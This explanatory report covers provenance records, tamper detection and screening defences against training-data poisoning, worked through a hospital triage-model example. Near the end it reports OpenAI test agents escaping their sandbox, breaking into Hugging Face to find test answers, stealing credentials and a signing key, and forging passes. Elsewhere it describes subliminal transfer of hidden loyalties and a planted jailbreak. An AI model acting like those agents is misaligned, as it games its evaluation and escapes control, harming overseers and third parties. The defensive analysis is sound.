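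A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, began as formats for listing software components. Software bills of materials spread partly because a 2021 US executive order called for suppliers to give them to federal buyers. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. A developer can use SPDX to record that a model was trained on a particular dataset, which is not the main focus of the other formats. However, the dataset is normally listed as one component, so the history of its rows has to be recorded elsewhere.

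| Format | Mainly describes | Smallest unit it is built for | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | Origin, rights and permitted use of business data | Column of a table, in the OASIS plan | OASIS |
| Croissant 1.1 | Files, structure and, optionally, derivation | Single record | MLCommons |
| Content credentials | Origin and edits of media | Single media file | C2PA |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Components of a model or product | Dataset or model | Linux Foundation and OWASP |

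The hospital could reasonably use the Data & Trust Alliance's eight areas as a questionnaire for the contractor, Croissant for the datasets, and a bill of materials for the finished model, but no format makes up for a missing writer code.

Buyers have no official threshold to use either. Sackley complains that Britain has no standard or certification process that defines a trusted training dataset. The firmest requirement so far comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which made Croissant files with "responsible AI" fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Those fields cover topics including how the data was collected and labelled.

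### What audits of public datasets found

The best-known audit comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers. In 2023 Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets and checked the licences shown on popular hosting sites. They reported licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A wrong licence is a legal problem and doesn't mean that anyone has poisoned the data. But a licence is one of the easier details to copy correctly, so these results give little confidence in entries that are harder to get right.

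*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduce datasets. A language model searched each paper for the 30 pieces of information in the study's Croissant checklist and found 19.2 on average. More than 99% of the papers gave basic details such as the dataset's name and creator, and more than 90% discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter stated when the data was collected. Without that date, an investigator who knows when an attacker controlled a website cannot tell whether the data was collected from it during that time.

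People checked the model's answers for only 102 of these papers, and they judged the answer fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. In those 102 papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no documented value, compared with 11.9% of the basic ones. The study counts only what a paper states, so some of the missing facts may be on the dataset's web page. But the researchers favoured heavily downloaded datasets with a paper attached, so the average public dataset is probably documented less well.

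The reviewers disagreed even about who had published a dataset. Some named the site that hosted it, some the conference where the paper appeared, and others the authors' university. Their agreement score for this field was −0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two honest people can therefore fill in the same form differently, and an investigator who searches by publisher will miss some datasets.

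Arda and colleagues tested 24 AI extraction systems for filling gaps in dataset records and found them far from reliable on long descriptions that need facts from several parts of a paper. The appeal of using AI is scale, since Hugging Face gains more than 32,000 datasets a month. But an invented collection method is worse than a blank, because people are unlikely to look for an answer that already seems to be there.

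### Data written by another model

Once the hospital knows that W14 used a chatbot, it has to correct the method entry for his 200 rows. The entry should give the model and version that produced each reply, the base model it was built on, the instructions W14 gave the chatbot, and whether he edited the reply, because "written by AI" is too vague to be useful.

*AI Integrity*, a June 2026 paper by Banerjee and Aarne, recommends recording which model generated each synthetic sample because of an effect called subliminal learning. The paper cites research by Cloud and colleagues in which a "student" model trained on data from a "teacher" model acquired one of the teacher's traits, even though the data had nothing to do with that trait. The effect occurs only if the two models come from the same base model.

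The hospital could meet that condition without noticing. It might use its first reply model to draft training examples for a second one, and fine-tune both from the same base. If somebody had corrupted the first model, its drafts might pass on the hidden behaviour even though every draft read like a sensible answer to a patient. The hospital could not spot the risk from product names, because two chatbots with different brands can share a base model. The record therefore has to include the generating model's base, the data used to fine-tune it, and any earlier model that wrote some of that data.

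Secret loyalties are hidden dispositions to serve an attacker's interests across many situations. Subliminal learning is one way a model might pass them to its successors. Banerjee and Aarne report no case of this happening, and they judge that current models lack the capabilities for sophisticated loyalties. There is better evidence for the simpler claim that unwanted traits can pass between models through harmless-looking data.

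Reading the drafts may not help. *AI Integrity* reports that in a related attack, Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when it had been told exactly how the attack worked. When the content looks innocent, the name of the model that wrote it may be the only warning. This evidence suggests that the hospital could avoid the subliminal effect by generating its examples with a model built on an unrelated base, but this would not prevent the generator from writing openly bad advice.

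The lineage will often stop at a commercial model whose developer does not disclose its training data. NSA and its partners tell customers to seek assurances about that data and to be cautious without them. If the developer gives none, the hospital should enter "unknown" and the date it asked, because a blank could mean that nobody asked.

### How records fail

Metadata often disappears by accident. Many websites delete the metadata inside a picture when they resize it, and a screenshot never had the original's credentials. Inside an organisation, metadata is usually lost in a merge like the one that drops the writer codes, or in an export to a simpler file type. The symptom is a column that suddenly goes blank or has the same value, such as "contractor", in every row. Missing credentials are almost no evidence that a picture is fake, because so many genuine pictures have lost theirs.

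False statements are harder to spot than missing ones because a record with a lie in it looks complete. The contractor's statement that there was "no AI drafting" was false from the first day, and a digital signature would only have shown who made it. The hospital's best chance of catching such a lie is to compare entries that a liar would have to keep consistent. For example, 200 replies over six weeks is about seven per working day. If W14's timestamps put all 200 on two afternoons, somebody should ask how he wrote them. An attacker can also alter a truthful record afterwards, which is why the NSA and its partners want organisations to secure metadata along with the data.

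Many provenance records are also too coarse. OASIS's *Call for Participation* set a goal of consistent tagging "down to database, table, and column levels". All 4,000 of the contractor's replies sit in one column, so even a perfect column-level record would not distinguish W14's replies from everyone else's. Croissant 1.1 allows provenance for individual records, but this requires more storage and more work for whoever prepares the data.

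Web-crawled data is harder to check. The curator of a link list sees each picture once and can record what it looked like, but NSA and its partners point out that a web crawl has no such original view to compare with later copies. It is worth logging the address, the time and the content the crawler received, but nobody can tell from the log whether the page was already poisoned. *AI Integrity* describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails, and a crawl log would have recorded its source as an ordinary address on a popular code-sharing site.

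The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards accurate material that only one site publishes, and it works poorly if sites copy from one another. The agencies recommend that organisations unable to check the data properly avoid web-crawled datasets until some trust infrastructure exists, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice.

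### How far a partial record helps

Even an incomplete record can narrow a search. Suppose the hospital has lost the writer codes but still knows which rows came from the contractor. A nurse who reads one reply a minute would need 550 hours to read all 33,000 rows but only 67 hours to read the contractor's 4,000, so the incomplete record saves most of the work. With the writer codes, she could read W14's 200 rows in under three and a half hours.

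This holds if somebody has a reason to suspect the contractor. A provenance record doesn't show which rows are bad, so investigators need a lead from elsewhere, such as a confession or a misbehaving model.

Partial records may also leave too many poisoned replies in the dataset. If W14 planted 200 poisoned replies and the surviving codes cover a share c of his rows, deleting everything traceable to him leaves 200 × (1 − c) poisoned replies. With 70% coverage, 60 remain, which is above the hospital's planning threshold of 50. Coverage has to exceed 75% to bring the number below that threshold.

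That calculation assumes that codes go missing at random, but an attacker has good reason to strip or falsify the codes on his own rows. If he can do so, he can reduce c to zero even when every other row is coded correctly. The search then clears his rows and may even point to an innocent colleague. The hospital can limit this risk by keeping rows without a writer code out of training until someone has established where they came from, and by preventing the contractor's writers from editing the codes.

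## Detecting changes to stored and downloaded data

A provenance record helps the hospital only if nobody can secretly change it or the rows it describes. An administrator, or an intruder with a stolen password, could change a label and leave the file looking the same as before. To catch this, the hospital hashes the data when it arrives and again before each use.

### The procedure in order

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners contains all the steps, though it spreads them over several chapters. In working order they are:

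1. The collector hashes each item on arrival.
2. The collector signs the list of hashes.
3. The signed list goes into an append-only log, a record that nobody can alter or cut without detection.
4. Anyone who downloads the data hashes what they received and discards the items that do not match.
5. The training software repeats the check before every run and stops the run if it fails.

At the hospital, the data manager hashes the contractor's 4,000 rows on 13 April. Each hash covers the reply, the date and the writer code, so nobody can change a code from W14 to W15 unnoticed. When the nurses correct 450 labels in May, the corrected rows get new hashes, and each nurse signs her own changes. The June run accepts only the latest signed version. If an intruder has altered 40 more labels by then, 40 hashes fail to match and the software stops.

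The agencies want a downloader to drop any item that fails its check and continue, but if a check fails before training, they want the run aborted and the whole database audited. This makes sense because files on other people's websites constantly change for innocent reasons, while a signed row in the hospital's own store should change only through a signed revision. A team with a deadline will be tempted to sign the data as it stands and restart, which would give the intruder's labels a valid signature. People who can restart a run should therefore not be able to sign data.

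A long run also keeps reading data for weeks after the opening check. The software can detect changes made during that time by hashing each batch as it loads. At 1 gigabyte a second, one processor core would hash 10 terabytes in under three hours.

### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte value called a hash. If one letter of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. But SHA-256 uses no secret key, so an intruder who can replace both a file and its published hash can compute a matching hash for the new file.

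A signature prevents this. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. The intruder can still compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

With a billion records, a separate signature for each would be bulky. A single signature on the whole list of hashes is compact, but then a person who wants to check one record needs the entire list. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, solves both problems. For four records A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function, the signer computes:

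h_A = H(A), h_B = H(B), h_C = H(C), h_D = H(D)

h_AB = H(h_A, h_B), h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)

root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

The signer signs only the root. To prove that C belongs to the set, the holder of the data supplies C, h_D and h_AB. The checker hashes C to get h_C, combines that with h_D to get h_CD, combines h_CD with h_AB to get a root, and compares this root with the signed one. A false C would produce a different h_C, h_CD and root.

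Four records take two hashes to prove, eight take three, and every further doubling adds one. A set of about a billion records (2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824) therefore needs 30 hashes:

30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

The checker also needs the signature on the root. The full list of hashes would be about 34 gigabytes.

The tree can also locate a change. If the hospital's 33,000 rows no longer produce the signed root, the software compares each half of the tree with the stored original. It then splits the half that differs and repeats the comparison, finding a single altered row in at most 16 steps.

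Hashes can leak short records. An outsider who sees the hash of a patient's one-line message can guess the message, hash the guess and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a different long, secret random number to each record before hashing it.

### What the log adds

A dishonest or hacked curator could sign two versions of a dataset, then send the clean one to auditors and the poisoned one to a chosen customer. Both signatures would be valid. To expose this, Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for datasets. They model the idea on certificate transparency, a system of public logs that helps browser makers and site owners catch wrongly issued website certificates.

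Such a log is itself a hash tree. The operator adds each signed dataset root to the end of the log and regularly publishes a root for the whole log. The operator can prove with a few hashes that yesterday's log is the first part of today's. Customers who compare the roots they received will notice if the operator showed them different histories.

If nobody outside the hospital ever sees its log, whoever runs the log can rebuild it from the beginning with false entries. The hospital can prevent this without making the log public by emailing the latest root to its outside auditor every week. The auditor only has to keep the emails.

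Append-only storage conflicts with the duty to delete old or private data, and the agencies accept that some deletion may be necessary. To allow deletion, the hospital can keep only hashes in the log. When it has to delete a patient's message, it deletes the row and the random number and leaves the hash, which reveals nothing without them.

### Data that was bad before anyone signed it

A signature can only reveal changes made after signing. W14's 200 chatbot drafts were already in the file when the data manager hashed and signed it on 13 April, so every later check passes. The signature may even make poisoned data harder to catch, because a reviewer who sees that it is valid has less reason to read closely.

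Signing data earlier leaves less time to tamper with it. If the contractor's writers signed each reply as they finished it, a colleague could not alter their work undetected during the six weeks of the job. Signing would not protect against W14, because he would be signing his own drafts.

The agencies want organisations to check data for malicious material before signing it, and curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset was clean when published, though the certificate's reliability depends on how thoroughly the data was checked.

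### Checking downloads from the web

For a dataset of links to pictures, the curator publishes a hash of each picture next to its link. Someone who buys an expired domain can still serve a poisoned picture, but anyone who checks the hash will reject it.

A hash can reveal changes to a picture only if it is computed from the picture itself. The curators of LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, at first released hashes of only the addresses and captions. People also have to use the hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity photographs, did supply hashes of the pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

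Hashes that a curator adds years after a dataset's release may not detect files that were replaced earlier. According to the researchers, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so the hashes now published for it probably come from a later download. If someone replaced an image before that download, the replacement would pass the hash check.

The main drawback of strict checking is that it throws away good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, from a 2018 download. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, and left a third of the original dataset.

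Few of those changes could have been attacks. Only about 1% of the dataset's pictures were on expired domains, and a picture's hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses it. When the researchers searched this dataset for repurchased domains, exact hashes flagged two domains that a looser comparison had not. Both were false alarms, because the domains had the same owners as before and the pictures had been re-encoded.

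A perceptual hash tolerates more change, because it gives similar values to pictures that look alike. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They are useful for finding copies but provide poor security, since an attacker can design a poisoned picture that keeps the original's value. The curator could instead store and distribute the pictures directly. That removes the risk of pictures changing behind their links, but LAION-5B would take several hundred terabytes, and many curators publish links because of storage costs, privacy or copyright.

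A developer with billions of pictures can probably use the strict check and replace the pictures it loses with new ones. The check is harder on a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment on an old dataset. Curators could reduce the losses by following the agencies' advice to download their own lists periodically, review whatever has changed, and then remove or flag it.

The hospital's list of public health pages has no hashes. The first download has to serve as the reference version, so somebody should review the pages at that point. After that, the hospital should train from its own copy and never fetch the pages again.

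### Snapshots and live crawls

Hashing doesn't help against a false edit that gets into a Wikipedia snapshot, because the hash is computed from a snapshot that already contains the edit. The defence is to require edits to survive for longer before a snapshot can capture them, and Carlini and colleagues worked out two ways to do this.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. The English edition's snapshot takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable sequence. If the order were random over 24 hours, the attacker would have to keep the edit alive for the whole period. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism, so the protected share would be:

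1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

That assumes the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit each time somebody removes it.

The alternative is to copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. On the English Wikipedia, editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Only trusted moderators' corrections can count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text after its last review.

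Both figures are averages over the English edition. An attacker could pick an article with little activity or a language edition with few moderators. Neither method stops an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader.

A crawl of the open web has no editors and no approved original version to check against. Even a large change since the last crawl is weak evidence of tampering, because honest owners sometimes rewrite their pages completely. Hashes can still show that two developers have identical copies of one Common Crawl release, which protects the data after it is crawled.

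### Protecting the keys

Anyone who steals the private key can forge signatures that nobody can tell from real ones. Organisations can keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder who controls the attached computer can still request signatures, so the hospital should also require a second person to approve each one. The four administrators who can write to the database should not be signers.

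If someone steals the key, the log limits the damage. As long as the hospital knows roughly when the theft happened, it can keep trusting signatures logged before then and reject later ones. The agencies also encourage using trusted certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns each public key. Without one, an attacker could present a new key as the data manager's.

They also advise quantum-resistant signatures, because a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in the most widely used signature schemes and then forge signatures. SHA-256 is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. NIST published two general-purpose replacement signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024.

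The new signatures are large. At ML-DSA's middle security level, each takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common current scheme. Signing a billion records one by one would add about 3.3 terabytes, but a hash tree needs only one signature for the whole set, so the size hardly matters. The reason to switch early is that people use datasets for many years. For the hospital, switching is still less urgent than separating signers from administrators, because attackers can already steal passwords.

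### Signing datasets and models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 after working with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The software hashes every file in a folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. The same method works for a folder of data. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025.

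A signer can use their own private key or a service called Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts for minutes and is tied to an email address or other login. With Sigstore, small teams don't have to guard a key for years, though a thief who takes over the login can also sign. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, which would reveal who signed and when, and the hospital may not want that.

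Each check covers a whole file. If the 33,000 rows are in one file, a failed check shows that something changed but not which row, so the hospital would still need its own hash tree to find the changed row.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Signatures on a dataset and a model do not show that the model was trained on that dataset. The hospital can sign a statement that links the two by their hashes, but an outsider has to trust the hospital that it is true. There are three stronger methods, but each has a serious weakness.

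One way to check what data a model was trained on is to repeat part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out a protocol for this. The developer saves the model's state at intervals and commits to the data it used and their order. A verifier later picks some of the intervals, retrains on the declared data from the saved state at the start of each one, and checks whether the result agrees with the next saved state.

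The first drawback is the amount of storage required. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common figure for everything needed to resume training, one saved state of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 156 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take 156 terabytes. The verifier also needs to see the data, so no outside party can check the hospital's patient messages.

Spot checks are also bad at finding a small amount of poisoned data. Suppose the verifier repeats 10 of the 1,000 intervals, which takes 1% of the original computation. If the developer used 250 undeclared documents, one in each of 250 intervals, the verifier has a 94% chance of repeating at least one affected interval. If all 250 are in one interval, the chance is 1%. Repeating an affected interval might still not reveal the undeclared documents. Graphics processors do not reproduce a calculation to the last digit, so the verifier has to tolerate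 small differences, and one extra document may change the parameters by less than the verifier tolerates.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. For training, these proofs are still too slow to be practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days, and the largest model in the 250-document study was 1,300 times bigger.

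Secure hardware is much faster. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that the computer's own administrator cannot read or alter. It can check the dataset's root, run the training and sign a statement identifying the code, the data and the finished model. NSA and its partners recommend enclaves for keeping data unaltered during processing. But everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign such statements. The attack requires physical access, so enclaves are reasonable protection against a remote intruder, but their signed statements are weaker evidence when the developer owns the machines.

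### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began escaping from their isolated test environment onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, one of the main dataset sites. They were looking in its datasets for the answers to their test, ExploitGym (Fortune, 2026). No human adversary directed them, but someone trying to poison datasets would want the same access.

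Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that such findings cover only the systems and logs investigators examined.

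The agents had the means to alter data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Agents then published a dataset built to attack Hugging Face's servers and used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen files. The report's account of the intrusion describes no changes to records that other people train on, but an edit made through a dataset owner's account would look like an ordinary update.

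Hugging Face keeps datasets in version-controlled repositories, where each version has an identifier computed from its contents. A user who had recorded that identifier before July could request the same version and compare it with their own copy. Owners can also sign their updates, but this is optional. A user who requested a dataset only by name would get the latest version, regardless of who had written it. Hashes from the same site are also weak evidence when an intruder may control the site. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but offered no method for verifying datasets.

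An incident at OpenAI shows why a name is not enough to identify a software package. OpenAI's agents put their own package into an internal store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but later requests for that name could have received the substitute. A download tool that checked for the original's hash would have rejected it.

The agents also stole a key that the store used to sign access passes and forged administrator passes with it, which the store accepted. On 19 July, six days after the theft, agents in a separate test found the key material in the store's files and did the same. Those passes controlled access to software, but an attacker with a stolen dataset-signing key could similarly sign altered data, which would pass signature checks until somebody noticed.

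Hash checks would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face itself, which began when the site's servers processed the malicious dataset. The file was exactly what its author had uploaded, so its hash would have matched.

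## Screening data and testing models for poison that records miss

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the contractor's file since 13 April, but the replies in it may already have been bad by then. To find out, the hospital has to examine the replies themselves, which is called screening, and then test the model trained on them.

### What screening looks for

An outlier filter measures every record and flags those that lie far from the rest. The measure can be as simple as a reply's length, or it can be an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly divides the records at random points and flags those that end up alone after only a few divisions. It is good at finding gibberish, but it would probably miss a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose, and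 it might flag a legitimate reply about a rare disease.

Duplicate filters look for near-copies, because an attacker who needs 50 poisoned records may copy one record 50 times with small changes. The software cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. For each pair of texts, it divides the number of runs they share by the number that occur in either. A pair that shares 80 of its 100 different runs scores 0.8, and the software treats any pair above a chosen score as copies. Rewording lowers the score, so these filters mostly stop attackers who reword little. They also remove repetition that no attacker planted but that could still skew the model.

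Word-frequency filters flag words that appear more often than expected. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, divided each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset. If "marigold" appears 60 times in the contractor's 4,000 replies and three times in 4,000 staff replies, its ratio is 20. This method can expose an unusual trigger word, because the word has to recur in the poisoned records, but not a trigger made of everyday words. The ratios also depend on the reference dataset. The contractor's writers followed a style guide that hospital staff never saw, so phrases common in that guide would get high ratios too.

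Clustering uses a model's internal representations, the values it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose someone puts a small yellow square on some pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". A model trained on these pictures recognises real cats by their features and the mislabelled dogs by the square, so its internal values for pictures labelled "cat" may fall into two groups. Activation Clustering checks for that split. Spectral Signatures flags records whose internal values are far from the average along the direction in which those values vary most. Both methods work best on a model that has already learned the poison, so using them means training once to find the bad records and again without them. A ready-made embedding model avoids the extra training, but it hasn't learned the trigger, in this case the yellow square, and may not separate the groups.

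None of these filters checks what a text means, but a language model used as a reviewer might catch a reply that tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. In the simpler of two versions that Draganov and colleagues tried, the reviewer read 1,000 records, listed suspicious themes and then removed every record that matched one. A reviewer can flag only what its training lets it recognise as wrong, and a poisoned record might contain instructions to approve it. The hospital can afford to run all five kinds of filter on its 33,000 rows, but a developer with billions of documents will usually run the cheaper ones on everything and the reviewer, which is expensive at that scale, only on doubtful sources.

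### Why a good filter can give a million false alarms

Imagine a developer with 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. The developer's filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

true alarms = 0.90 × 250 = 225

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned. A person who checked one a minute would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, to check them all.

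Now suppose the provenance records show that all 250 came from a source that supplied 100,000 documents. The developer runs the same filter on that source alone:

true alarms = 0.90 × 250 = 225

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,750 ≈ 1,000

Nearly one alarm in five is real, and the same person could check them all in about 20 hours. The developer achieved this improvement with the same filter by removing 99.9% of the clean documents from the search.

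This calculation assumes that the provenance records are right, that no poison came from anywhere else, and that the person checking can recognise poison on sight. It also assumes that the filter has the same error rates on the smaller set, although a single source may be odder or more uniform than the whole collection. The 90% is the most doubtful figure, because an attacker who can get the filter can test the poison against it first.

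Improving the filter enough to make up for missing records would be very hard. For half the alarms in the full collection to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 440,000 clean documents. Adding a second filter with the same error rates would help more. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 200 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones would fail both. In practice their mistakes overlap, because an unusual but clean document often triggers both.

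False alarms matter much less if the developer deletes whatever the filter flags. That removes 1% of the clean data, which developers using a web crawl can usually spare, and leaves 25 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' tests, even 100 were too few for the gibberish backdoor, so automatic deletion at these rates would probably defeat it. This is a good reason to filter even when nobody has time to check the results. But if the filter flags unusual text more often, the model may lose much of what it could have learned about rare diseases or minority languages.

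The hospital's dataset is small enough for people to check every reply that is flagged. If 50 of the contractor's 4,000 replies are poisoned, the same filter correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags about 40 others. A nurse could read all of these, about 85 replies, in under an hour and a half.

### Medical misinformation in training data

Fluent false statements are among the hardest kinds of poison to screen for. A 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues tested how they affect a medical model. The researchers simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

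In an experiment quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. They generated the 2,000 articles needed, about 500 tokens each, for $5. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

That is a modest increase for eight times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed. But this poison had no trigger, so ordinary patients could receive the harmful answers without an attacker doing anything more. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*), so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning of the poison.

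Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch harmful answers. Their software compared the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. It flagged any claims the graph did not support. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful output.

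Artsi and colleagues also give an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines sensitivity (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged answers that really were harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. That share is likely to be larger in a working hospital if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test.

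The main advantage of this check is that it can catch a wrong answer whether the model made it up or an attacker planted it. It can't assess claims about things missing from the graph, such as a new treatment, and it would be little help with the hospital's urgency labels, because how soon a patient should be seen depends on the whole message. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, concludes that benchmark scores alone cannot be the main sign that a model is safe. It advises developers and health systems to test models with adversarial misinformation and to compare their output with biomedical knowledge bases.

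Screening can also fail completely. In a February 2026 study, Draganov and colleagues found poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They conclude that defenders also need provenance records, audits of a dataset's overall pattern and audits of the model after training. In their tests, the model audits only sometimes revealed that an attack had occurred, and they did worse when the hidden behaviour needed a trigger.

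### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

A certified defence proves that a given number of poisoned records cannot change a particular answer, without having to find those records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes their most common answer.

A hash of each record's contents determines which part the record goes into, so inserting a record changes only one part. If the software assigned records in order instead, one insertion near the top would move every later record into a different part and could affect all the models. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model.

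Suppose the hospital trains 50 models to judge how urgent a message is. For one message, 40 vote "urgent" and 10 vote "routine". An inserted record can corrupt only one model, and the most it can do is move that model's vote from "urgent" to "routine", which narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions the answer is certain to survive is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

(40 − 10) / 2 = 15

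After 15 successful insertions the vote is 25 to 25. If the hospital's rule gives ties to "urgent", the answer is still "urgent". If ties go to "routine", the answer holds through at most 14 insertions.

Altering a record changes its hash, which can move it to another part, so each alteration counts as a deletion plus an insertion. This vote is therefore certain to survive only seven alterations. The limit also varies by message, and an answer that wins by 27 votes to 23 can withstand at most two insertions.

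The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). But the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting defences assume the poisoned samples are a small fraction of the dataset.

Splitting the data makes each model less accurate because it has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training pictures. With 50 parts, the vote was right for 70.2% of test pictures, far below what ordinary training achieves. For at least half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay so after any nine insertions or deletions in the training data. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to five changes.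 The method did much better on handwritten digits, which are easier to learn. The vote of 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, was right 93.4% of the time, and for half the test images the correct result was guaranteed to withstand more than 500 changes.

Protection reduces accuracy less if an attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures but use only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this version with 1,000 parts was 89% accurate, and half the test pictures could still be classified correctly after 392 labels were changed.

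The label-only version would suit the bank whose intruder changed 40 fraud labels, but it would not have stopped that attack. Suppose the bank split its payments into 100 parts and each part happened to get one of the 100 night-time gift-card purchases. If every model followed its one example, the next such purchase would get 80 votes for "fraud" and 20 for "legitimate". That verdict can withstand at most 30 changed labels. After 40 changes, most of these purchases are labeled "legitimate", so most of the models would vote "legitimate" too.

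Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote is impractical for large language models. The biggest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split 50 ways, that leaves 5.2 billion tokens for each model, which by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for 260 million parameters, a fiftieth of the original size. The developer would also have to run all 50 models for every answer. Even a unanimous vote of 50 withstands only 25 insertions, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models, each smaller still. Votes are also hard to count when the answers are free text, because two models can give the same advice in different words.

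*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid training many models. It follows one training run and calculates, for each parameter, a range that includes every value a permitted amount of poison could produce. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer, poison within that limit cannot have changed it. The ranges are overestimates, so a failed check does not show that an attack would work. For now, certified defences are realistic for small classifiers like the bank's, but not for the model that drafts the hospital's replies.

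### What TrojAI learned from testing finished models

Many organisations use models whose training data they will never see. The US intelligence research agency IARPA therefore focused its TrojAI programme on finding backdoors in trained models. The programme started in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026.

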